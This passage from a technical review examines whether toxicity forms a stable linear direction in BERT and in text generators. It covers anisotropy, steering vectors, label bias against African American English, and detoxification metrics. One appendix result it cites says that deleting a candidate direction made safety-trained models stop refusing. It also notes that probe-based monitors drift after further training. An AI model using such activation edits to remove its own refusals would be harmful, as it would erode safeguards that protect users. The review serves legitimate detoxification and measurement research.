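This is partly because the corpora occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. The highest-activating sentences from Quora and from the novels are therefore often at different distances along the same direction.

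A toxicity probe trained on pooled corpora can learn to identify the corpus instead of toxicity if the corpora have different toxicity rates. Suppose 40% of the comments in one corpus are toxic and 10% in another of equal size. Then 80% of the toxic comments come from the first corpus, but only 40% of the neutral ones do. A direction that only identifies the corpus would have a ROC-AUC of 0.70 on the pooled data and 0.50 within each corpus.

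The other part is that sentences with similar content lie close together, so the top ten often come from a single neighbourhood. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among the top ten with the distances to each sentence's nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more for directions with a pattern (0.026) than for those without (0.010). The difference is clear over all the data ($p = 0.0004$) but weaker within QNLI ($p = 0.09$) and the other Wikipedia text ($p = 0.064$). Both scores are also near the bottom of a scale that runs to 1, so the paper's conclusion that the patterns come "primarily" from local geometry is stronger than these results support.

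Unusual sentences account for many of the top places. On Quora, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the patterns still changed between corpora after the researchers left out the furthest 10% of sentences.

They distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but only within the region that one corpus occupies. In the earlier example, toxicity pointed right in forum A and left in forum B, so it had two dataset-level directions. A local concept forms clusters and has no direction. For example, suppose that abusive comments cluster at 2 and 8 on a line and neutral ones at 0, 5 and 10. The nearest neighbours of an abusive comment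 would also be abusive, but no single threshold on the line would separate abusive comments from neutral ones.

### Word frequencies along a neuron

To look for global directions, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences of a corpus by their value on a neuron, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from the first group to the last. On Quora, for instance, "quick" became steadily rarer as the value on neuron 275 increased. They did this for all 768 neurons and for the 915 words that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus. Five groups can be ranked by a word's frequency in 120 ways, and only 2 of these are steady trends, so chance alone would produce a trend in 1.7% of cases.

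| Corpora | Trend in every corpus listed | Same way in every corpus listed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one corpus | 22.7–29.6% | – |
| QNLI and other Wikipedia text | 10.9% | 10.7% |
| QNLI and Quora | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| QNLI and novels | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| All four | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The last column sums the paper's figures for rising and falling trends. The 1.7% chance rate applies to a single corpus, so it is the wrong baseline for the rates of 1.6% and 1.9% in this column. If trends in the four corpora were independent, the rates for the separate corpora would imply that only about 0.06% of neuron–word pairs trend the same way in all four. The observed rate is about 25 times as high, or some 11,000 pairs. This is good evidence that BERT has some global directions.

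The words with the most trends shared by all four corpora are mainly grammatical. The quotation mark has such a trend along 125 neurons, "can" along 120 and "is" along 99, and none of the 20 tokens with the most trends is an insult. (Some of them, such as "can" and "would", occur in polite requests, but they are far too common to indicate politeness.)

Most trends are less general. Of those in QNLI, 47% recur the same way in the other Wikipedia text, 28% on Quora and 26% in the novels. Only about half recur even within Wikipedia, probably because counts of rare words are noisy, so the Quora and novel figures should be compared with 47% rather than 100%. By that measure, a change of genre loses a bit less than half of the trends that one would expect to recur.

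Some trends also seem to reverse between corpora. For QNLI and the novels, the two columns differ by 1.5 percentage points, or a fifth of the pairs with a trend in both corpora, presumably because the word rises in one and falls in the other. For the two Wikipedia sources, the difference is only 0.2 points.

These results are evidence that most words have dataset-level directions and a few have global ones. A trained toxicity direction could be more stable than a single neuron because it can combine many coordinates. The same five-group test, with labelled abuse in place of words, would show whether toxicity rises steadily along that direction in each corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues warn that removing bias along a direction could have unintended effects on sentence models unless researchers validate the direction on several datasets.

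### A few dominant coordinates

Comparing directions across corpora usually involves cosines, and anisotropy can distort these, as it did for the word axes. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found the narrow cone in every layer of BERT after the input, and Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the effect to between one and five "rogue" dimensions. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so one can calculate how much each coordinate adds:

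$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. They also removed the coordinate that contributed most and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates explained.

| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation that the rest explain |
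|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 21.3% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 98.7% |

In BERT's second-to-last layer, the cosine similarity between two word vectors depends mostly on one of their 768 coordinates. With five coordinates removed, the average cosine similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model tested.

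A dominant coordinate affects difference vectors less than the original vectors. The cosine between (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.98, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. Subtracting the second vector from the first gives (0, 2), which removes the large coordinate. This works only if that coordinate is nearly the same in both texts. That seems to be true in BERT's last layer, where the remaining coordinates still explained 99.0% of the variation in distances between tokens after Timkey and van Schijndel removed the one with the most variance. The figure was only 43.4% in layer 11, and 56.6% in RoBERTa's last layer.

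A later review, *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), reports a finding that the vectors of BERT and RoBERTa do not form a narrow cone but drift in one shared direction. If every embedding is $\mu + z(x)$, with the same drift $\mu$ for every text, then $\mu$ cancels in a difference vector, and a probe can absorb it into its threshold. But if corpora $A$ and $B$ have different average embeddings, a probe fitted on $A$ scores every text in $B$ too high or too low by

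$$w\cdot(\mu_B-\mu_A).$$

The threshold then fails even if the direction transfers perfectly. The review also describes isolated clusters with vectors spread evenly inside each one, which is consistent with corpora occupying separate regions.

Timkey and van Schijndel's preferred remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines between words then agreed better with people's similarity ratings in nearly every layer, except for the early layers of BERT. For transfer tests, though, researchers must choose which corpus's mean and standard deviation to use. Suppose the standard deviations are (1, 1) in corpus $A$ and (1, 4) in corpus $B$, and a probe has the weights (1, 1) in standardised coordinates. In the original coordinates, its direction is (1, 1) in $A$ and (1, 0.25) in $B$, which is 31 degrees away. Two researchers could disagree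 about whether the direction is the same in both corpora because one uses standardised coordinates and the other uses the original ones.

### Later corrections to this picture

Only some encoders have dominant coordinates. Parupudi (2026) calls an encoder crowded if a single coordinate has more than 1% of the total variance (*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*). If 768 coordinates shared the variance equally, each would have 0.13%. Nine of the 19 models in the study were crowded, including BERT and RoBERTa, but multilingual BERT was not.

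Parupudi then deleted from each model the ten directions with the most variance and compared cosines with labels for similarity, paraphrase and entailment. In the crowded models, the average rank correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417. In the others it fell by 0.014, because their leading directions contained useful information. Before the deletion, measures that are less sensitive to large coordinates had outperformed the cosine in the crowded models. Deleting the top ten directions removed 87% of that advantage, while deleting ten random directions removed 10%. The nine crowded models include text generators such as GPT-2, the most extreme case, so these averages are not estimates for BERT.

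The dominant coordinates can also contain the attribute being measured. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models and then classified texts with a threshold on the single coordinate that had the most variance. For positive versus negative sentiment, using this coordinate instead of the full model lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 77.6% in BERT and from 94.4% to 63.9% in RoBERTa. But on the QNLI classification task, the relative loss from using only BERT's fifth-largest coordinate was just 0.56%. Deleting large coordinates to get better cosines could therefore delete much of the signal too. However, fine-tuning may have put the information in those coordinates.

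*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, by Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), reviews other reasons not to treat uneven spaces as merely defective. For example, perfectly even spaces are not always compatible with clusters or linear classification. The paper also tests the common explanation that frequent words cause the unevenness. In text generators, the vectors of frequent words moved less during training, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and movement. In EuroBERT, a recent family of encoders, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one, so an explanation that fits text generators may not fit encoders.

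### Words that move with their context

Even with a well-behaved space, a toxicity direction could fail because BERT gives the same word a different vector in each sentence. Ethayarajh measured how different these vectors are. If a word occurs in $n$ sentences with vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$, its self-similarity is the average cosine between them,

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\ne j}\cos(h_j,h_k),$$

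minus the average cosine between random words in the same layer. In BERT, self-similarity fell in higher layers. Among the words with the lowest values were "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have several meanings, so the variety of contexts seems to matter more than ambiguity.

The dominant coordinates in BERT's vectors exaggerate how much a word's vector changes with context. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020), clipping the outlying coordinates of BERT and RoBERTa raised self-similarity, the average similarity between a word's vectors in different contexts. Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates and found high self-similarity in every layer of every model they tested. BERT's vector for an insult therefore remains recognisable across contexts, which helps a toxicity direction transfer if it depends on particular abusive words. The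 change from neutral to toxic may still differ between contexts.

Ethayarajh's best-known figure is that a single fixed vector can explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. This seems to measure only how the vectors vary around the word's average, so it probably doesn't rule out a fixed direction. If vectors of similar length have an average cosine of $c$, their shared direction accounts for at least a share $c$ of their squared length. Random tokens in BERT's last layer have an average cosine of 0.37, so a single vector should explain at least 37% even for unrelated words. Ethayarajh reports less than 5% for BERT even before correcting for the tendency of all vectors to point in similar directions, which makes sense only if the analysis first subtracted each word's average vector.

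On that reading, the 5% is the share of a word's movement around its average that lies along the axis where it moves most, so no other axis, including a toxicity axis, could account for more. This mildly supports a fixed direction, because context would scatter words over many directions instead of pushing them back and forth along one. To find out whether the movement along the toxicity axis is small compared with the step from neutral to toxic, we would also need toxicity ratings of the same words in different sentences.

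### From explicit to implicit abuse

The evidence so far concerns words and sentences in general rather than abuse specifically. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, tested general abuse classifiers on new material, anti-Asian hate speech related to COVID-19. The classifiers were fairly reliable on explicit abuse from outside their training data but failed to detect new types of implicit abuse.

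The result for explicit abuse and the partial transfer of the 2021 toxic subspace between corpora both support a shared direction, but only weakly. Explicit abuse uses many of the same words everywhere, so a classifier that only counts swear words would transfer too.

To explain the failure on implicit abuse, they adapted a method from computer vision called concept activation vectors, applying it to a RoBERTa classifier. The basic method has three steps:

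1. Collect the embeddings of texts that show a concept, such as explicit abuse, and of other texts. Train a linear classifier to separate them and take its direction $v$, scaled to length 1.
2. For a text with embedding $h$, calculate $\nabla g(h)\cdot v$, where $g$ is the abuse classifier's score. This is how fast the score rises as the embedding moves along $v$.
3. Report the share of texts for which the result is positive.

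This method measures the direction's effect on the classifier's output, so it tests whether the classifier uses the direction as well as whether the attribute can be read from the embedding. If $g$ is linear, with weights $u$, the result is $u\cdot v$ for every text, and the share is either 0 or 1. The method is informative about individual texts only when the classifier has non-linear layers after the embedding.

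It can also reveal an attribute that the embedding contains and the classifier ignores. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding measures explicit abuse, the second measures implicit abuse, and the classifier's score is

$$g(x,y) = \max(0,x) + \max(0,y-2).$$

A neutral comment at (0, 0) and an implicitly abusive one at (0, 1) both score 0. The score doesn't change if either comment moves slightly along the second coordinate, so its sensitivity to implicit abuse is zero. Yet a new linear probe on the same embeddings would easily separate the two comments.

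Nejadgholi and colleagues extended the method to individual texts with a measure called the Degree of Explicitness. They found it useful for choosing informative examples of implicit abuse from unlabelled texts in the new domain to add to the training data. This suggests that part of the problem is a lack of such examples. But if training also updates the encoder, an improvement doesn't prove that the original vectors contained the necessary information.

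### Whether the direction, the labels or the data failed

A direction fitted on corpus $A$ can do badly on corpus $B$ for several reasons, and a single transfer score can't tell them apart. Refitting one part at a time can. The error rates in this table are invented:

| What one refits on $B$ | Error on new texts from $B$ | What the improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | – |
| Only the threshold | 24% | The average score differs between the corpora |
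| The direction and threshold | 13% | The best direction differs |
| A small non-linear network | 12% | Little non-linear structure |

The remaining 12% could come from information that the encoder lacks or from inconsistent labels. If annotators flip a random share $r$ of the labels, a classifier with a true error rate of $e$ appears to have an error rate of $r + e(1-2r)$. With 10% of labels flipped, a classifier that is wrong 2% of the time appears to be wrong 11.6% of the time.

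The drop from 24% to 13% in this example doesn't prove that BERT's geometry changed between the corpora, because the annotators of $A$ might have labelled insults while the annotators of $B$ labelled attacks on social groups. Relabelling a sample of $B$ by the rules for $A$ would test this. If $A$'s direction works on the relabelled sample, the difference in labelling caused the drop. In their 2026 tests, Schröder and colleagues compared linear and non-linear probes by moving them between datasets, but didn't separate changes in geometry from differences in labelling.

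### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

A toxicity direction learned from biased labels can also track dialect, even if BERT represents toxicity and dialect perfectly. Annotators who don't speak African American English may mistake its ordinary expressions for abuse. Suppose a fifth of the tweets in a corpus are in the dialect, and 10% of tweets are abusive both in the dialect and outside it. The annotators recognise all the real abuse, but they also mark 20% of the harmless dialect tweets as toxic. Dialect tweets then make up about 41% of the tweets labelled toxic.

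In this corpus, 28% of dialect tweets and 10% of the others end up with a toxic label. Dialect tweets then make up 41% of the tweets labelled toxic and 17% of those labelled neutral. If abuse shifts an embedding by $v$ and dialect shifts it by $m$, the average embeddings of the two labelled groups differ by

$$0.74\,v + 0.25\,m.$$

If $v$ and $m$ are perpendicular and equally long, this direction is 18 degrees away from the true one. If they are still perpendicular but the dialect shift is three times as long as the abuse shift, the angle is 45 degrees, and harmless dialect tweets score at least as high as abusive tweets outside the dialect. Correcting the labels would remove the $m$ term completely, but changing the encoder would not fix the problem. If the representation were at fault, even a new probe trained only on correctly labeled dialect tweets would fail to separate the abusive ones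 from the rest.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, can cause errors because the training data lack them. Suppose a slur adds 3 to an embedding's first coordinate, x, and the second coordinate, y, is 1 in hostile texts and −1 in friendly ones. Every training text is either hostile with the slur, at (3, 1), or friendly without it, at (0, −1). The boundary with the widest margin gives the score $3x + 2y - 4.5$.

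| Text | Position | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, with slur | (3, 1) | 6.5 | Yes |
| Friendly, without slur | (0, −1) | −6.5 | Yes |
| Friendly, with slur | (3, −1) | 2.5 | No, flagged |
| Hostile, without slur | (0, 1) | −2.5 | No, missed |

The same gap in the training data causes the false alarm on the reclaimed slur and the missed implicit abuse. The second coordinate alone would classify all four texts correctly, so a shared toxicity direction exists, but the probe did not learn it. Adding friendly texts with the slur to the training data moves the boundary to $y = 0$, which corrects both errors.

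This remedy requires the text to contain some sign of friendliness. If a group member and a hostile outsider post identical text, BERT gives both posts the same embedding, so no classifier, linear or otherwise, can label them differently without information about the speaker or the conversation.

### Adding the preceding conversation

Giving BERT the preceding comment adds context, but it can make a direction fitted on isolated comments less reliable. Suppose a toxic reply of 10 tokens follows a neutral comment of 40. If the embedding is the average over all 50 tokens, the reply contributes only a fifth of it. An insult that moved the reply's own embedding by 1 along the toxicity direction now moves the average by about 0.2, which is below a threshold of 0.5. If BERT reads both comments but the embedding averages only the reply's tokens, the insult's effect would stay roughly the same size,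 and the earlier comment could still influence the embedding.

Context also changes what the neutral version of a text should be. In *Don't Take This Out of Context!*, Yerukola, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had the text generators GPT-3.5 and GPT-NeoX rewrite texts to change their formality, sentiment or toxicity. They gave the models the preceding text, a random context or no context. The texts for toxicity were 2,900 replies from three collections of conversations. One reply answers a question about a zombie apocalypse with a crude joke about suicide. Without the question, GPT-3.5 turned the joke into a sincere statement of hopelessness. When given the question, it wrote that the person would rather not think about a zombie apocalypse.

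People preferred the rewrites with context for all three attributes, and judged them better at preserving the intended meaning. Common automatic measures that compare only the original and rewritten sentences, including one based on Sentence-BERT embeddings, barely correlated with these preferences (0 to 0.3). Versions that also used the context reached correlations of 0.4 to 0.7, and a new measure that combines similarity to the original with fit to the context reached 0.7 to 0.9.

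These experiments expose a problem for the constant offset, although they don't test a direction in an encoder. If the same toxic reply $t$ needs the neutral version $n_1$ after one comment and $n_2$ after another, subtracting a fixed vector from $h(t)$ can't produce both, and neither can any non-linear function of $h(t)$ alone. Yerukola and colleagues note that most human evaluations of restyling also omit the preceding context, so a method can pass them even if its output would make no sense in the conversation.

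## Consequences for detoxification, steering and measurement

If the step from neutral to toxic text varies, subtracting one fixed vector from BERT's embeddings leaves an error that is easy to calculate. Fixed vectors still often reduce toxicity in text generators, partly because a generator has no original message to preserve. Using a direction to measure toxicity is riskier, because the scores depend on the corpus used to derive the direction.

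### The error from one fixed vector

Take $N$ toxic texts $t_i$ with neutral counterparts $n_i$. Let $d_i = h(t_i) - h(n_i)$ be their difference vectors and $\bar d$ the average difference. Subtracting $\bar d$ from $h(t_i)$ gives a point that differs from $h(n_i)$ by $d_i - \bar d$. Each text therefore misses its neutral counterpart by exactly its own pair's deviation from the average. Over all pairs, the mean squared miss is

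$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert d_i-\bar d\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert^2 - \lVert\bar d\rVert^2.$$

In the first example from the opening section, the steps were (1, 0) in forum A and (0.2, 1) in forum B. Their mean squared length is 1.02, and their average, (0.6, 0.5), has a squared length of 0.61. Subtracting this average leaves a mean squared miss of 0.41, which is 40% of the original squared distance.

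No other fixed vector does better, because subtracting $u$ instead of $\bar d$ adds $\lVert u-\bar d\rVert^2$ to the mean squared miss. This also limits how large a multiple of $\bar d$ is worth subtracting. Subtracting $2\bar d$ brings the miss in the example back to 1.02, and in general it gives the same mean squared miss as subtracting nothing. In the other example, where toxicity pointed right in one forum and left in the other, $\bar d$ is zero, so subtracting it has no effect.

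If there are many pairs and their differences are equally long, with an average cosine of $c$ between them, the best fixed vector misses about $1-c$ of their squared length. The subject swaps that Zhang and McCoy made in ModernBERT had an average cosine of 0.89, so a fixed vector would miss about 11%. It would miss about 80% if the differences were 78 degrees apart.

The effect of a miss on a text depends on the direction of the miss. Subtracting (0.6, 0.5) moves the toxic text in forum A from (1, 0) to (0.4, −0.5). The text still counts as toxic because 0.4 is above the boundary at $x = 0.1$. Its second coordinate also falls by 0.5, although toxicity does not affect that coordinate in forum A. If the second coordinate represents topic, the subtraction has damaged the content and left some of the toxicity.

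Subtracting an inaccurate toxicity direction can also change a tweet's dialect. In the earlier example of biased labels, the average difference between toxic and neutral tweets was $0.74v + 0.25m$, where $v$ was the shift due to abuse and $m$ the shift due to African American English. Subtracting this difference from an abusive tweet in the dialect removes 74% of the abuse and 25% of the dialect. Scaling it up to remove all the abuse removes 34% of the dialect.

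### Fixed vectors in text generators

The best evidence for a usable toxicity direction comes from models that generate text. Steering such a model means adding a vector to its internal activations as it generates text. In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built steering vectors from pairs of texts. They generated 10,000 texts with GPT-2 large without a prompt, kept the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic, and used GPT-4 to rewrite each one politely. They then dropped pairs whose two texts differed too much in likelihood, since the difference between them might reflect fluency instead of toxicity.

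Each of the model's attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) has its own steering vector, which is the average difference over a random sample of these pairs. A linear probe measures how well each head separates toxic from neutral text, and the method applies stronger steering to heads that separate them better.

Across 25 continuations of each RealToxicityPrompts prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 57% to 6%. It fell from 55% to 17% in LLaMA2-7B, but only from 66% to 38% in OPT-6.7B, while perplexity (how poorly another model predicts the text) doubled. Li, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction is only an approximation and that it requires toxic and neutral text to be linearly separable, which isn't true everywhere in a model.

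The results still show that fixed vectors can be useful even when the offset isn't perfectly constant. But Perspective both selected the toxic examples and scored the results, so the method may partly have learned to avoid whatever Perspective scores as toxic.

How well steering works may depend on how much abusive text was in the model's training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter OLMo models from scratch on a fixed amount of filtered web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25%. They fitted linear probes to every attention head using 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and benign statements about minority groups.

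The probes were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none. The average gain was small (a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points), but more heads reached especially high accuracy. Steering the 30 best heads gave larger differences:

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen (0–100) | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
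| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 2.85 |

At about the same loss, the model trained with 10% 4chan data was less than half as toxic as the model trained without it. Larger proportions of 4chan data made the steered models more toxic again.

The proposed explanation is that a model with more features than dimensions has to let their directions overlap, and that rare features overlap most. Li, Chen and colleagues measure a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature:

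$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\ne i}\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert.$$

Subtracting one unit along $v_i$ changes the reading along $v_j$ by $v_i\cdot v_j$, so removing a more entangled feature does more damage to other content. In a tiny model with 12 features in four dimensions, rare features became less entangled as their share of the training data rose. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which presumably contain little abuse, so its toxicity direction might be more entangled than that of a model trained on forum posts. However, the experiment didn't include encoders.

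### Failures and unreliable vectors

*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how text generators represent whether a statement is true, but an appendix describes a failed attempt to find a single toxicity direction using ToxiGen. The first candidate was the difference between the average activations for toxic and benign texts. When it was deleted, the models stopped refusing outright but still didn't write toxic text. Deleting a second candidate, derived by comparing two models, made the output unintelligible.

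This is weak evidence against a toxicity direction. The appendix gives no figures, and the models had been through safety training, so the deleted direction may have represented refusing requests. The experiment also tried to make a polite model abusive by deleting a direction, whereas the OLMo experiment successfully steered a model away from abuse on the same dataset.

Even when steering along one direction works, many other directions may work too. In Gemma-2-9B, Yu and colleagues found five perpendicular directions for truth, and random mixtures of them switched the model's answers about 97% of the time. Only one of the five had any real overlap with the difference between the averages (cosine 0.23).

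Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties that predict when steering will fail. For each of 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as preferring a larger reward later to a smaller one now, he averaged 250 difference vectors to build a steering vector and tested it on 500 new questions.

In Braun's experiments, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the positive and negative examples separated clearly along the vector. The error formula would suggest the first finding, although it concerns distances between embeddings and Braun measured the model's answers. None of the 36 behaviours tested was toxicity or a writing style.

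Braun's results also show that a stable vector may not steer well. For most behaviours, including many that were hard to steer, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs. An average can be stable even when the individual differences don't agree. If $c$ is only 0.05, the formula from the section on word axes gives the average of 150 differences a cosine of 0.94 with the shared direction, but subtracting that average would correct only about 5% of the squared difference in a typical pair.

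### Why these results don't automatically apply to BERT

Steering can affect every new token a generator outputs, because the generator's later layers process the altered activations before it outputs the token. A BERT sentence embedding is the model's final output, so subtracting a vector from it only produces another vector. Turning that vector into text requires a decoder, which introduces its own errors.

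Detoxifying a comment also has a stricter standard of success than steering a generator. The result should be fluent and inoffensive, but it should also make the same point as the original. This is why the distance to the neutral counterpart matters, and DeStein's 6% does not measure that distance.

The negative results don't carry over to BERT either. BERT has no safety training that makes it refuse requests, so it can't fail in the way the models in the ToxiGen attempt did. The location of the toxicity signal varies even among generators. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) compared activations for toxic and neutral prompts in five models. One of their two methods found the strongest signal in the first few layers of TinyLlama but in layers 19 to 23 of Llama-3.2-3B. A layer that works for one generator is therefore a poor guess for another, and even more so for an encoder.

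### When a score measures the corpus

Auditors can use a direction to score texts by $w\cdot h(x)$, then count how many exceed a threshold. Everything that influenced $w$ also affects the count, including the annotators' idea of toxicity, the topics of the abusive comments and the dialects in the corpus.

For example, suppose 5% of comments are toxic in each of two forums. In the forum that supplied the training data, the score flags 80% of toxic comments and 10% of neutral ones, so it flags 13.5% of all comments. In the second forum, people discuss a topic that raises the scores of neutral comments. The score still flags 80% of toxic comments there, but it flags 20% of neutral ones, so it flags 23% of all comments. An auditor comparing the two overall percentages would conclude that the second forum was 70% more toxic, although the two are equally toxic.

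A score can also go out of date when the model changes. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, fitted a direction that separated reasoning problems from factual questions in a small text generator. After further training, the separating direction had turned by about 63 degrees (a mean cosine of 0.45), but a new probe still separated the two groups perfectly. A monitor that kept using the old direction could become unreliable even though the model still encoded the distinction.

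The same preprint illustrates that a perfect score can mean little. The direction reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on those questions, but a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 0.99.

Detoxification research has similar problems with its own measurements. Three papers tested DExperts, which adjusts a generator's word probabilities using one model trained on toxic text and another trained on non-toxic text. All three applied it to GPT-2 large, but they disagree about its effect on fluency:

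| Paper | Perplexity without DExperts | Perplexity with DExperts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxification reversal (2023) | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| DeStein (2024) | 27.3 | 74.4 |
| DAPI (2025) | 18.8 | 58.2 |

The papers used different texts and settings (the first row is for non-toxic prompts), so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a reader would conclude from the first paper alone that DExperts does little harm to the text, and from either of the others that it ruins it.

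Toxicity scores can also mislead. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, found that an automatic scorer rated DExperts less toxic than their own method. People comparing 50 pairs of outputs judged their method less toxic in 18.8% of cases and DExperts less toxic in 9.4%, with ties in the rest. The sample was small and the raters agreed only modestly, but the disagreement with the scorer is a reason not to rely on a single one.

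Beniwal and Singh measured toxicity with two automatic scorers. In two models, editing the attention layers to reduce toxicity increased the share of outputs that one scorer flagged as toxic, by 4.6 and 3.6 percentage points. Beniwal and Singh suggest that the edits may have triggered refusals, which the scorer classified as toxic.

### Checks before using a direction

Some inexpensive checks would reveal most of these problems:

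1. Test the direction on at least two corpora that had no part in fitting it, and report ranking and accuracy at the old threshold separately. Relabel a sample by the original rules to see whether the annotators are responsible for any drop.
2. After removing a direction, train new classifiers on the cleaned embeddings instead of relying on the old one.
3. Measure the miss on matched pairs of toxic and neutral texts that the vector hasn't seen. Divide it by the mean squared difference before the subtraction, so that 1 means no better than doing nothing.
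4. Train a small non-linear network on the same embeddings, with plenty of examples, and see whether it does better.
5. Compare the probe with a classifier that uses only word counts, and refit the direction whenever the encoder changes.

A toxic text rarely has just one acceptable neutral version, so matched pairs need some care. ParaDetox, one of the datasets Beniwal and Singh used, pairs toxic texts with neutral ones of similar meaning, but another writer might have worded the neutral versions differently. To estimate this effect, two people can independently rewrite the same sample of toxic texts. Half the mean squared distance between their versions estimates the part of the error that comes from the choice of wording, which no detoxification method that sees only the toxic text could be expected to remove.

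Pairs can also share an artefact of how people made them, such as the mask tokens in the 2021 experiment, so any set of pairs needs a control with equally large but harmless edits.

### Several vectors instead of one

If different kinds of abuse shift a text in different directions, the obvious remedy is to use a separate vector for each kind. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) tried this on GPT-2 large in *DAPI*. They fitted five vectors to Wikipedia comments, one each for insults, identity hate, obscenity, threats and other toxic comments. At each step, their method subtracts the vector most similar to the model's current state, or does nothing if no vector has a positive cosine with that state.

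Before the researchers added a penalty that pushed the vectors apart, the vectors for insults and obscenity were similar, with a cosine of 0.76, but those for insults and threats had a cosine of only 0.25. So in this generator, a linear classifier uses quite different directions for different kinds of abuse.

| Category | Toxicity without steering | One vector | Several vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
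| Obscenity | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insults | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity hate | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threats | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

The rarity of some categories can't fully explain where a single vector falls short. Cho and colleagues conclude that a single vector fails on rare categories, of which threats are the rarest, with 478 examples against 8,449 for obscenity. But it still reduced toxicity by 41% for threats and 32% for identity hate, compared with 47 to 48% for the two common categories. Using several vectors also greatly improved the results on insults, which are common.

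In a simplified version of the method, removing the vector for other toxic comments raised average toxicity from 0.140 to 0.274, which is worse than the 0.224 for one general vector. The named categories therefore don't cover all the toxicity that the general vector reduces.

The full method lowered average toxicity to 0.089 and left perplexity almost unchanged, but perplexity was measured on Wikipedia text, where the method may rarely switch on. In the version without the vector for other comments, perplexity matched the unsteered model's to four decimal places. The human evaluation is better evidence about fluency, and evaluators rated the output about as natural as the unsteered model's.

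Using several vectors also creates a new way to fail, since the method can choose the wrong one. In the opening example, a separate vector for each forum would remove the miss entirely. But using forum A's vector in B, or the reverse, gives a squared miss of 1.64, four times the 0.41 from the average vector. Choosing between the two is therefore worthwhile only if the choice is wrong less than a quarter of the time. With $K$ equally common categories, and no variation within them, the limit is

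$$\frac{K-1}{2K},$$

which is 40% for five. Real categories vary internally, but that adds the same amount to the miss on both sides of the comparison.

### A new direction for every text

Leong and colleagues' method, toxification reversal, calculates a direction for each input. For every new token, GPT-2 processes the text so far twice, once after a prefix that announces toxic text and once after one that announces polite text. The direction is the difference between the two sets of activations. The model then processes the original text with this difference subtracted, more strongly in attention heads where the difference is large.

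For toxic prompts, this reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 84% to 63%, and for other prompts from 38% to 18%. Adapting to each input should help in principle, but DeStein's fixed vectors did better when Li, Jiang and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 large:

| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 57% | 27.3 | – |
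| DeStein, fixed vectors | 6% | 37.8 | 14% |
| Toxification reversal | 24% | 40.7 | 73% |
| DExperts | 9% | 74.4 | 246% |
| DAPT, fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 26% | 46.9 | not reported |

The developers of the winning method ran this comparison, so an independent replication would be welcome. It still suggests that a carefully built average can beat a direction derived from a single pair of prompts, which is probably noisy.

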